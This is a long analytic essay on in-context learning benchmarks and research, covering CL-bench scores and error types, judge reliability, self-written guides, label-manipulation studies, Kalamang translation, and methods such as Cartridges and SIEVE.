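With *p* = 0.917, S is 0.237, so a model that met 91.7% of the criteria would match GPT-5.1's score. The ten-model average of 17.2% corresponds to meeting 89.9% of the criteria. A model with a 91.7% chance of meeting each criterion would solve 71% of tasks with four criteria, like the drone delivery, and almost never solve the task with 114.

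By the same formula, a model that met 75% of the criteria without reading anything would solve only 0.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 probably met far less than 75% of the criteria without the contexts, but a solving rate near zero in the no-material baseline doesn't prove it.

Real criteria aren't independent, since misreading one rule can make an answer fail several. Assuming 16.6 criteria per task, GPT-5.1 could have met anywhere from 23.7% of them (if its failed answers met none) to 95.4% (if each failed answer missed just one).

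A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026), applies the same rule to tasks with 13.2 criteria on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of them. When the researchers lowered the pass mark to 60% of the criteria, its score rose to about 77%, so partial success is common. But if GPT-5.4 met each criterion independently of the others, a model that fully solved 19.3% of tasks would have reached the lower mark on nearly all of them. It fell short of that mark on almost a quarter of the tasks, so many of its failures were not near misses.

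### Failing for other reasons

Some of the failed answers that Dou and colleagues print show that the model had learned the material. One task provides the documentation for EZLang, a simple programming language for beginners, and asks for a program that records the time every 30 minutes until 5:30 p.m. Gemini 3 Pro wrote valid EZLang, according to the paper, but instead of following the requested schedule, its program waited one second between checks and stopped after five. The model explained that this would be easier to test in class.

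Another task gives an electron's positions at successive moments and asks at what angle it entered a magnetic field. In the first time step, the electron moves 6.49 × 10⁻⁵ units across the field and 12.75 × 10⁻⁵ along it, so the angle is arctan(6.49/12.75), or 27.0°. GPT-5.2 found the correct angle but failed the task because it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or state the units of the positions. The task needs only textbook physics, so it hardly tests whether a model can discover a law.

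The criteria can be questionable too. The *Gloomhaven* task calls for a summary in exactly ten one-sentence points that "doesn't need to be comprehensive or overly detailed". But the 14 criteria require it to cover conditions, elements, summoned creatures, monster behaviour and area attacks, among other things. GPT-5.2 followed the format and failed because its summary lacked detail.

Such criteria may be rare. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of 17,502 "specification items" in CL-bench to the task or its context. It found 71.6% of the items stated explicitly and judged only 0.4% impossible to derive. If these items are typical of the criteria, models usually had the information they needed to satisfy them.

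Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error. An answer can have more than one:

| Model | Ignored relevant context | Misused context | Wrong format | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% | 1.2% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% | 0.3% |

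Weaker models ignored relevant material more often, but strong and weak models misused it about equally often. Across the ten models, 33% to 46% of failed answers had format errors. Following a format set out in the context requires using it, but isn't the same as learning an unfamiliar subject.

However, format errors can't explain most of the failures. If GPT-5.1's answers with format errors had contained no other errors, fixing the format would have raised its score from 23.7% to about 51%. The real improvement would be smaller, because many of those answers had other errors too. In *CL-bench Life*, only 11% to 16% of failed answers had format errors, yet the average score was even lower than in CL-bench.

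The CL-bench results suggest that models of that generation could learn from context but often made at least one mistake when a task had many requirements. GPT-5.1 went from solving almost no tasks to solving nearly a quarter, and some of its other answers must have been partly right. Dou and colleagues describe the results as evidence of a "nascent capacity" to learn from context.

It is also unclear how well people would do. The paper has no human scores, because the experts who wrote the material already know the answers and other people may lack the background to understand it. Dou and colleagues suggest testing newcomers to each field after a fixed period of study. A careful newcomer would probably miss some criteria too, so the gap between 23.7% and human performance could be larger or smaller than it looks.

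### A model as the judge

GPT-5.1 marks all the answers, including its own. It receives the criteria and the answer but not the task or the context. *CL-bench Life* explains that including the task and context made the judge worse at following its instructions and could bias its marking. Without them, a valid answer can fail if the expert who wrote the criteria didn't foresee it. GPT-5.1 also has instructions to look for "implicit requirements" such as style, which might make it stricter than the written criteria.

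Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max mark answers as well, and both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time. People who checked 100 of GPT-5.1's judgements also found over 90% of them accurate. Raw agreement is a generous measure, though, because most answers fail. If two judges each passed a random 20% of answers, they would still agree 68% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

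κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, 90% agreement gives (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. *CL-bench Life* reports values from 0.71 to 0.77 for three pairs of judges, which is fairly good. Marking errors could easily change the order of models with similar scores, but they are unlikely to hide a very high score. Even if the judge had wrongly failed one answer in ten, GPT-5.1's true score would be only about 34%.

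### Longer inputs and more reasoning

All the models did worse on longer inputs. The main text of the CL-bench paper reports that Claude Opus 4.5 dropped by more than 20 points between inputs of "0-15K" and "120K+". These lengths are probably in characters, since the longest input in the benchmark is 65,000 tokens. The appendix gives bands of 0–4K and 32K+ tokens, and the main text's figures are 3.75 times as large, which is roughly the number of characters in an English token.

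According to the appendix's figures, most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, and 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of tasks. All of these inputs are far shorter than a million-token context window, so the models weren't exceeding their context limits. They may have had trouble finding or combining information in longer texts. But the tasks with long contexts are also different tasks, and could be harder for other reasons. Adding irrelevant text to the short contexts would help separate the two explanations.

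*CL-bench Life* found no steady decline in performance as contexts got longer when models reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 did best on contexts above 32,000 tokens, where it solved 23.1% of the tasks. However, nearly all of those contexts are activity logs, since the other kinds reach only about 35,000 tokens, so comparing lengths here also means comparing different kinds of task.

More reasoning helped, but not much. GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench rose from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort, with gains of 5.9 points on management and on experimental data. Moonshot's Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points from reasoning. GPT-5.2 gained nothing or did worse in several subcategories. On *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.4 improved from roughly 15% at low effort to about 22% at the highest setting, with smaller gains at each step.

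### Messy everyday records

The contexts in *CL-bench Life* are the sort of records that people accumulate in everyday life. Its 405 tasks, each with its own context, are divided equally among conversations, fragmentary notes and revisions, and activity logs. In one example, the model reads a long group chat about a book club dinner and has to work out the final date and place, who is coming and who organised it. In another, it reads workout logs from before and after an injury and has to work out which muscle groups suffered most.

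GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks, 19.3%, compared with 1.7% when it saw only the question. Ten models averaged 13.8%. GPT-5.4 solved 30.4% of the tasks on group conversations and the same share on game logs, but only 10.4% of those on fitness, health and similar self-tracking records. In those records, a trend may appear only after the model has combined many small entries.

When models failed, they had usually read the relevant material but misinterpreted it. Between 76% and 84% of failed answers misused the context, while 35% to 45% left something relevant out. In group conversations, the most common mistake was confusing people's roles. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the woman who had created a chat channel as its senior member and described the person who made the final decisions as her subordinate.

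The models were also inconsistent. The researchers ran five models repeatedly on a sample of 50 tasks, and the share of tasks solved on every run fell sharply as the number of runs grew. A correct answer on one run is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the task reliably.

These tasks involve less skill learning than most of CL-bench, because a chat log about a dinner contains facts rather than a reusable method. They are better evidence of how well models piece together scattered information, which models also have to do when learning from a disorganised source.

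### Figures, tables and maps

CLBench-V has 3,443 items that mix text and images. Wei and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, had the best overall score, 0.2847 out of 1, compared with 0.1894 for GPT-5.4. Its lead depends on one set of 1,063 multiple-choice questions about scientific figures, where it scored 48% and the other models scored between 9% and 16%. Recalculating the averages without that set moves InternVL from first place to last.

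Scores of 9% to 16% are suspiciously low for multiple-choice questions, since guessing among four options would give 25%. The software that extracts the chosen letter from each answer may have failed on some models' responses, although the questions could also have more than four options.

One of the two sets of tasks that test the learning of new knowledge consists of 96 CL-bench tasks with their tables converted to images. Four of the six models solved none of them, and GPT-5.4 solved one. Qwen3.6-27B solved nine, but it also judged all the answers, including its own. Reading tables from images may make these tasks much harder, but a problem with the conversion or the marking could also explain why so many models scored zero.

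In the other set, a model reads a recent medical paper up to the results section and has to predict the findings. The score for each of the 581 papers is

s = max(0, (correct findings − unsupported findings) / reference findings)

If a paper has five reference findings and the model predicts three of them along with two unsupported ones, it scores (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. InternVL averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08. A model that makes many predictions can lose all its credit to unsupported ones, so part of this gap may come from making fewer predictions rather than from better understanding. The findings are missing from the text, so the task tests scientific forecasting more than learning from a document.

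The choice of judge also affects the scores. Wei and colleagues had five models grade the same Qwen3.6-27B answers on the tasks that need a judge, and the average score ranged from 0.24 to 0.31. Many of the tested models differ from each other by less than this.

### A guide that the model writes for itself

A person facing a difficult manual might make notes and test themselves before using it. Ctx2Skill, the method in *From Context to Skills*, has a model do something similar. Several copies of the model work through the same context:

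1. One copy, the Challenger, invents five practice tasks and writes criteria for marking them.
2. Another, the Reasoner, attempts the tasks with the help of a written guide to the context.
3. A judge marks the answers by the all-or-nothing rule.
4. Two further copies study the failed answers and revise the guide. Another two study the solved tasks and revise the Challenger's instructions, so that the next tasks are harder.

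After five rounds, the model gets the finished guide along with the full context and attempts the real tasks. Its weights don't change.

The practice tasks can become so extreme that the guide fills up with special cases. With guides from the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of CL-bench, but with guides from the fifth it solved only 14.7%. Ctx2Skill therefore keeps the guide from every round and tests them all on a set of hard practice tasks and a set of easy ones. For each set it calculates

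ρ = (tasks solved + 1) / (tasks in the set + 1)

and it picks the guide with the highest product of the two values. Suppose that each set has five tasks. A guide that solves all the hard tasks and none of the easy ones gets 6/6 × 1/6 = 0.17, while one that solves two of each gets 3/6 × 3/6 = 0.25. The second guide wins, although it solves fewer tasks in total, because the product penalises a guide that does very badly on either set.

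These are the percentages of CL-bench tasks that three models solved:

| Model | No guide | Guide written in one pass | Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1 | 22.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 21.4 |

The guides are derived from the contexts, so the gains suggest that models overlook information they can find with more work. But *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* found that twelve existing methods improved little on putting the full context in the prompt.

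There are two reasons to discount the gains from Ctx2Skill somewhat. First, GPT-5.1 is the judge in both the practice rounds and the final test, so a guide may partly teach the model what scores well with this judge. This also means that a stronger model marked GPT-4.1's practice work. Second, GPT-5.1 scored 21.1% without a guide at its default reasoning effort. At high effort, it had already scored 23.7% without a guide in Dou and colleagues' tests, only about two points below its result with Ctx2Skill.

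Guides also work for models that didn't write them. GPT-4.1 scored 16.1% with GPT-5.1's guides, almost the same as with its own. GPT-5.1 scored 23.1% with GPT-4.1's guides, below the 25.8% it reached with its own, so its own guides evidently contained something useful that GPT-4.1's lacked. But GPT-4.1 gained nothing extra from GPT-5.1's guides, which suggests that its main difficulty was applying what it read.

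## Is the model acquiring a new skill or recognising an old one?

A higher score with the teaching material doesn't show whether the model learned the skill from that material or already had it. In *task recognition*, the context identifies a task the model already learned in training. In *task learning*, the model learns the input-output rule from the context. Experiments have found both. Recognition explains much of the gain on familiar tasks, but it can't explain how models follow newly invented rules.

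### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". To predict the next word of a document in pretraining, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues argue that the model treats a prompt in the same way, by working out what the examples have in common. In symbols:

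p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all tasks in pretraining, and p(task | prompt) is the probability that the prompt is an example of that task.

Suppose there are only two possible tasks, naming a nationality and naming an occupation, and the nationality task has a probability of 20% before any examples. A nationality word such as "German" has a probability of 0.9 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task, where a biography might say "German physicist". Bayes' rule multiplies each task's probability by the probability of the example under that task, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After one such example, the nationality task has 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the occupation task has 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of the nationality task rises to 0.18/0.26, or 69%.

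| Examples | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% |

The last column looks like a learning curve, but the examples contain nothing about Marie Curie. Her nationality was in the weights all along.

Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions become as good as possible as examples accumulate, if the task was among those in pretraining and is distinct enough from the others. Wies, Levine and Shashua (*The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, 2023) also conclude from a mathematical model that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Both theories treat pretraining text as a mixture of tasks and describe how a model finds the right one, so they don't cover tasks outside the mixture.

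Real models may not follow the formula exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Under this property, a learner's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after one more observation, sampled from its own current predictions. A model that violates this property could still be recognising tasks, but less consistently than a Bayesian learner would.

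### Fitting a new rule

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model can learn a function it has never seen. The functions were *linear*, meaning that they multiply each input number by a fixed coefficient and add the results. For example, if the inputs (1, 1) give 5 and (1, −1) give 1, the coefficients must be 3 and 2, so (4, 1) gives 14.

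In one study, researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on prompts that each contained examples of a different random function with 20 coefficients. They then tested it on new functions. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

The model can't have been choosing from a list of memorised functions. It was trained on 32 million functions, but using the closest of these would have given an error of about 0.2, which is higher than the model's own error. Another version was trained on only 10,000 functions and was about as accurate, even though its closest match would have given an error of about 0.5.

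This is strong evidence that the coefficients came from the context. However, Garg and colleagues trained the model only on linear functions, so it already had the general skill of fitting one. Its method was also approximate, because its predictions stayed accurate for new inputs up to twice the usual size and then slowly got worse, whereas the standard method, *least squares*, works at any size. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, likewise found that transformers performed well under mild changes in the data but not under severe ones. Hill, Eyre and Creager, in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, reject the comparison with least squares altogether.

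How could a network fit a function without changing its weights? *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that its layers imitate *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts weights in training by repeatedly nudging them in whatever direction reduces the error. Take a function with one coefficient, w, which starts at 0, and one example in which the input 2 gives 6. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

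w = 0 + 0.1 × (6 − 0 × 2) × 2 = 1.2

After the first step, the prediction for a new input of 5 is 1.2 × 5 = 6. Further steps change the 1.2 to 1.92, then 2.35, and approach the correct value of 3.

Attention can produce the same prediction without calculating w. In its simplest form, it compares the new input with each example and adds up the examples' outputs, each weighted in proportion to that similarity. Here that gives 0.1 × 6 × (2 × 5) = 6. One layer of attention can therefore match one step of gradient descent, and several layers can match several steps.

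The paper reports strong evidence that small transformers trained on simple problems of this kind find this solution. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they instead use a faster method, which also accounts for how the slope of the error changes. In either case the network would be fitting a rule, but a language model trained on text may work differently from these small networks, which learned from numbers.

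### Weight changes that never happen

More recent work describes the effect of a context as an *implicit* change to the weights. In a transformer, attention combines information from the context and passes the result to an ordinary neural network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that removing the context and changing the first weights of that network, W, can give exactly the same output. If the network's input is *a* without the context and *a′* with it, the smallest change that works is

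ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Suppose a single weight of 3 receives an input of 2 without the context and 4 with it. The output with the context is 3 × 4 = 12. The formula gives a change of 3 × (4 − 2) × 2 / 2² = 3, so the new weight is 6, which produces the same output without the context, since 6 × 2 = 12.

The computer never makes this weight change. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random weights that can't do anything useful. A page of irrelevant text would have its own implicit weight change, so the equivalence alone is not evidence of learning.

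Their experiments on linear functions are more informative. The implicit changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and they were closely aligned with the changes from fine-tuning. A learned rule should work for every question, but the exact change differs from one question to the next, so Dherin and colleagues combined the changes for up to 100 questions into one fixed change. In a one-layer model, this fixed change came close to reproducing the context's effect on new questions, which suggests that the context had supplied something reusable.

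*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to more realistic networks, but again tests it only on linear functions. Whether the implicit changes in a large language model resemble training is still unknown.

### Changing the labels

Researchers have tried to separate recognition from learning in language models by tampering with the labels in the prompt. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The two kinds of model should score as follows, if the flipped answers count as correct when the examples are flipped:

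| Labels in the prompt | Model that only recognises the task | Model that only learns from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | Chance |
| Flipped | Below chance | High |
| Arbitrary symbols | Chance | High |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave random labels to the examples in prompts for 26 datasets. They used six models, including GPT-3, in two ways each, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples apparently helped because they showed what sort of texts and labels to expect.

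This is good evidence of recognition, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't learn. They could already do tasks such as judging sentiment, so they had little need for the labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, argue that models do learn the relationship between inputs and labels, though not as conventional learning algorithms do.

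Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared correct labels, random labels and arbitrary symbols (numbers, letters or characters such as "@") on 16 datasets. They reassigned the symbols at random for each prompt because models learn in training to associate even "0" with "negative".

With random labels, scores stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, but large ones improved steadily. The largest GPT-3 model and Meta's 66-billion-weight OPT needed only 16 examples to do as well with symbols as with ordinary labels. Progress was slower on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

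According to Pan and colleagues, Jerry Wei and others (2023) tested models on flipped labels and also found that a model's ability to learn new labels depended on its size. Wei's group found that *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests, increased its reliance on the labels' usual meanings more than its ability to learn new ones.

All of these models are at least three years old. The claim that correct labels barely matter was already wrong for the largest models of 2023, and it is wrong for later ones too, since even some small models can adopt flipped labels.

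Some gains still come from recognising an old skill. Qwen3 8B kept most of its gain from extra examples even when the geometry solutions were mismatched, much as Min and colleagues' models did with random labels. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples bring out memorised training data, most effectively when they are given without labels. Where examples improved performance, the improvement was strongly correlated with memorisation. This doesn't prove that memorisation caused the improvement, but it is a good reason to distrust gains on well-known datasets.

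A single model seems to both recognise old skills and learn new ones. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) identified separate attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, for recognition and learning. The recognition heads steer the model towards the set of possible labels, and the learning heads steer it towards the correct one. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with more competition were worse at in-context learning.

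### How varied the training must be

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which a model stops choosing among known tasks and starts fitting new ones. Like Garg and colleagues, they trained small transformers on linear functions, but controlled how many different functions were in each model's training data.

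A simplified case with one coefficient shows what they were looking for. Suppose a model has met only the coefficients 1 and 4 in training, and the prompt has two slightly noisy examples in which 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6. The true coefficient is 3. A model that chooses among known functions will settle almost entirely on 4, which fits better than 1, and will answer 40 for an input of 10. A model that fits a new function can use *ridge regression*, a version of least squares that allows for noise. With the noise level in the experiments, this gives

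w = (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 2.86

and an answer of 28.6, much closer to the correct 30.

Models trained on up to about 64 functions did as well as possible on those functions and badly on new ones. As the number of training functions grew, the models' answers moved closer to those of ridge regression. The effect of further training on the same functions changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below the threshold, it made a model rely more heavily on those functions, while above it, the model improved on new functions, even though it could have done better on its training data by assuming that every function was one from training.

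The threshold grew only moderately with the problem's difficulty, roughly doubling each time the number of coefficients doubled between 8 and 32. A model therefore doesn't need to have seen anywhere near every possible task. But Raventós and colleagues leave open whether this applies to language, because it is hard to say what counts as one task in a huge collection of text or how different two tasks are.

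Besides variety, the frequency of extreme cases in the training data may also matter. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) find that training on data where extreme cases are relatively common makes models better at picking the right task when conditions change, but worse at generalising, especially from few examples.

Ridge regression is also a Bayesian method. It assumes that any linear function is possible, whereas the other method allows only the functions on its list. Xie and colleagues' formula can therefore describe learning as well as recognition, depending on which tasks the sum includes. If the sum includes every linear function, "identifying the task" means working out the coefficients from the examples, which most people would call learning.

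### A stricter definition of learning

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a standard definition in computer science. A learner has learned a task if its error will very probably stay below a set limit, even on new cases drawn from a different distribution than the examples. In-context learning can meet this definition in principle, so de Wynter tested whether it does in practice.

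The nine tasks included deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros and whether a path through a maze is valid. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 each made 1.89 million predictions with up to 100 examples in the prompt. Since 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned the true rule could score at most 95%.

The models' average scores generally peaked with 50 to 100 examples. The best averages were 94% for spotting the sequence "abcabb" in a string and 80% for the even-zeros task, but only 61% for checking whether one string is the reverse of another, where guessing would get about half right. Simple algorithms such as decision trees beat the models' average performance on half the tasks, but the comparison is unfair to the models because the algorithms had a training set of 2,000 examples.

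When random words replaced the instructions, the models started badly but nearly caught up as examples were added, so the examples must have conveyed much of the task. But GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had the answer "no", even though such examples can't show what separates "no" from "yes". Many of the prompts also described the task, so GPT-4o may have been following the description.

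Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, and fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. That is a fair summary of the four models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, but the study left out models trained to reason before answering. De Wynter expects those to do better but remain brittle when conditions change.

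### Is recombining old abilities a new skill?

A sceptic could accept all the evidence of task learning and still deny that models acquire new skills. A model that learns to write "@" for positive reviews could already tell good reviews from bad ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the patterns in a prompt to concepts from pretraining, and that this could count as "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". Translating an invented language with abilities from pretraining could count as recognition too.

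As a general argument, this is too broad, because people also build new skills out of old ones, and it would rule out most of what schools teach. For example, a child who can multiply, subtract and compare numbers can't yet do long division. To learn the method, the child only needs to learn the order in which to use those operations, and we still say that the child has learned to divide.

It makes more sense to ask how much of the rule came from the context. Suppose a model knows ten operations on lists, such as reversing a list or dropping its first item, and a new rule applies five of them in a particular order. With repeats allowed, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible rules. To identify the right one, the model still needs log₂(100,000), or about 17, yes-or-no answers' worth of information, whereas choosing between nationality and occupation takes only one. Recognition and learning are then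 two ends of a scale, much as in Chollet's definition of intelligence, where a system gets less credit for what it already knew.

A narrower version of the sceptic's argument is harder to dismiss. A context may be able to combine abilities a model already has but not add a basic one. People also can't acquire some abilities from instructions alone, such as balancing on a bicycle or hearing the tones of Mandarin, which take practice. The rotation steps that models failed at in KOR-Bench's ciphers may be an example of a missing basic ability. But those models are from 2024, and nobody has a list of a network's basic abilities to check the claim against.

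### What would count as evidence

If the model is recognising an old skill, it should keep most of its gain when the examples no longer show the rule, as with random labels or mismatched solutions. When the rule is unfamiliar, it should wrongly give the answer that a familiar rule would produce, like the 40 in the example with coefficients.

If a model is learning a rule from the context, its answers should change when the rule is changed arbitrarily, including on cases that aren't in the prompt. The evidence is strongest when there are too many possible rules for training to have covered them. GPT-5 succeeded with Petty and colleagues' smaller invented grammars, which meet this condition, though the prompt stated the rules. GPT-6 Astra went further by succeeding at ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, where it had to discover the rules.

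The Kalamang experiments are less clear-cut. The models must have learned much of their Kalamang vocabulary from the book, but they may not have learned the language's grammatical rules.

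## How does learning from context compare with training on the same material?

Developers can teach a model to translate Kalamang by putting the grammar book's sentence pairs in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on them. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved much more from having the pairs in its prompt than from fine-tuning. But a small translation model fine-tuned on the same pairs translated into Kalamang better than Gemini did with all of them in its prompt.

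### The same sentence pairs, used two ways

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, the team took about 1,200 sentence pairs from Visser's grammar. They put all the pairs in Gemini's prompt and, separately, fine-tuned Gemini on them. They also fine-tuned NLLB, a specialist translation model with 1.3 billion weights. After fine-tuning, the models had to translate without seeing the pairs. The scores are in chrF++:

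| Model | Use of the sentence pairs | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | All in the context | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Fine-tuning | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| NLLB | Fine-tuning | 34.2 | 28.6 |

Gemini translated better with the material in its context than after fine-tuning on it, by 6 points into Kalamang and 14 points into English. Aycock and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning worked poorly because Gemini had already had so much training in following instructions.

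NLLB beat the prompted Gemini by 7.6 points when translating into Kalamang but trailed it by 4.5 when translating into English. Gemini's advantage in English probably comes from its much larger pretraining, which helps less with writing Kalamang. With 400 more pairs, NLLB rose to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English, and Gemini rose to 33.4 and 38.5. Fine-tuning NLLB took an hour on one GPU. The paper concludes that ordinary translation methods can handle MTOB adequately.

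This comparison somewhat understates what prompting can do, because one long list isn't the best way to present the pairs. With only five examples chosen for each word of the sentence, Gemini scored 38.9 into Kalamang and 33.4 into English, ahead of NLLB in both directions.

Training a model on the material and also putting it in the prompt can work better than doing either alone. When translating into Kalamang, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the pairs scored 18.5 with no reference material in its prompt and 28.8 with the glossed pairs in its prompt. The instruction-following version of Llama, without this fine-tuning, scored 20.3 with the glossed pairs in its prompt.

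### A stored memory of a book

A long prompt takes a lot of memory because each layer of a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, for every token. Attention compares later tokens with the keys to set the weight of each value. This store, the *KV cache*, grows with the length of the text. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a context of 128,000 tokens takes up 84 gigabytes.

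*Cartridges* replaces this store with a much smaller one, made by training. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the keys and values in the small store change. A cartridge is therefore neither fine-tuning in the usual sense nor ordinary in-context learning. The method, called Self-Study, works like this:

1. The software fills the small store with the keys and values of the first few hundred or few thousand tokens of the text.
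2. It cuts the text into passages of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
3. One copy of the model reads a passage and writes a question or request about it. Another copy, with the same passage in its context, answers.
4. Training adjusts the store until the model, using the store in place of the passage, gives nearly the same probability to each next token.

The last step is *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate the probabilities of another. It minimises

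D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where p is a token's probability with the passage in the context and q is its probability with the cartridge. Suppose the passage makes "fish" 90% likely as the next word and "dog" 10% likely. A cartridge that gives each word 50% has D = 0.37. At 80% and 20%, D is only 0.04, and it reaches zero when the probabilities match.

The simpler method of training the cartridge to predict the text itself produced almost perfect memorisation of financial documents but poor answers to other kinds of question. Distillation also worked better than training on the generated conversations alone, raising the MTOB score from 24.9 to 33.5 chrF.

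For the main MTOB test, the team made a cartridge from the full 484,000-token source of Visser's grammar for a Llama model with a 128,000-token context window. When translating into English, the model scored 11.0 chrF higher with the cartridge than with a prompt containing only the first part of the book. It did about as well with a prompt containing a hand-picked 60,000-token version. The cartridge let the model use a book too long for its context window, but someone who knew which chapters mattered could get a similar score without any training.

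Training a cartridge to perform as well as having the full text in the prompt takes about 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, so it only makes sense if people will ask many questions about the same text. Across the paper's benchmarks, cartridges used 38.6 times less memory than the full text and allowed text to be generated 26.4 times as fast when serving many users.

A cartridge persists as a file that an operator can load or leave out. It also does little harm to the model's other abilities. *Cartridges* compares it with *low-rank adaptation*, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable weights to the model. As the trained part grew, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3% with low-rank adaptation, but only to 54.3% with a cartridge.

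### Training on written rules

*SIEVE* instead changes the model's weights, starting from written instructions and three sample questions. One of its tests involves a shop with 30 discount rules. An employee gets 25% off home goods, then 20% off the whole purchase, and the code WELCOME10 takes off another $10. If no other rule applies, $100 of home goods costs $75 after the first discount, $60 after the second and $50 after the third.

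The method generates its own training data:

1. A model splits the instructions into separate rules.
2. A version of the model without instruction tuning picks a few rules that belong together. Instruction-tuned models kept picking nearly the same ones.
3. The instruction-tuned model writes a question that those rules apply to, using the three samples as a guide to the format.
4. It checks every rule and keeps only those that the question needs.
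5. It answers with only those rules in its context. Distillation then trains the model to give the same answer with no rules in its context.

After training on 8,000 generated questions, Qwen3 8B got 36% of the shop's prices right with no rules in its prompt. It got only 30% when the training answers came from prompts with all 30 rules, so selecting the relevant rules helped. SIEVE's reported 37.7% gain over the same model with all the rules in its prompt must be relative, because the trained model's accuracy was below 40%.

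Training on the rules worked better here than putting them in context, but the training answers came from a model that was given only the relevant rules, while the prompted model had to sort through all 30. A fairer test would give the prompted model only the relevant rules too.

The method also depends on the model being able to use the rules when they are in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B got only 4.5% of the prices right this way, so training it on its answers was little use, and it got 3.4% right afterwards.

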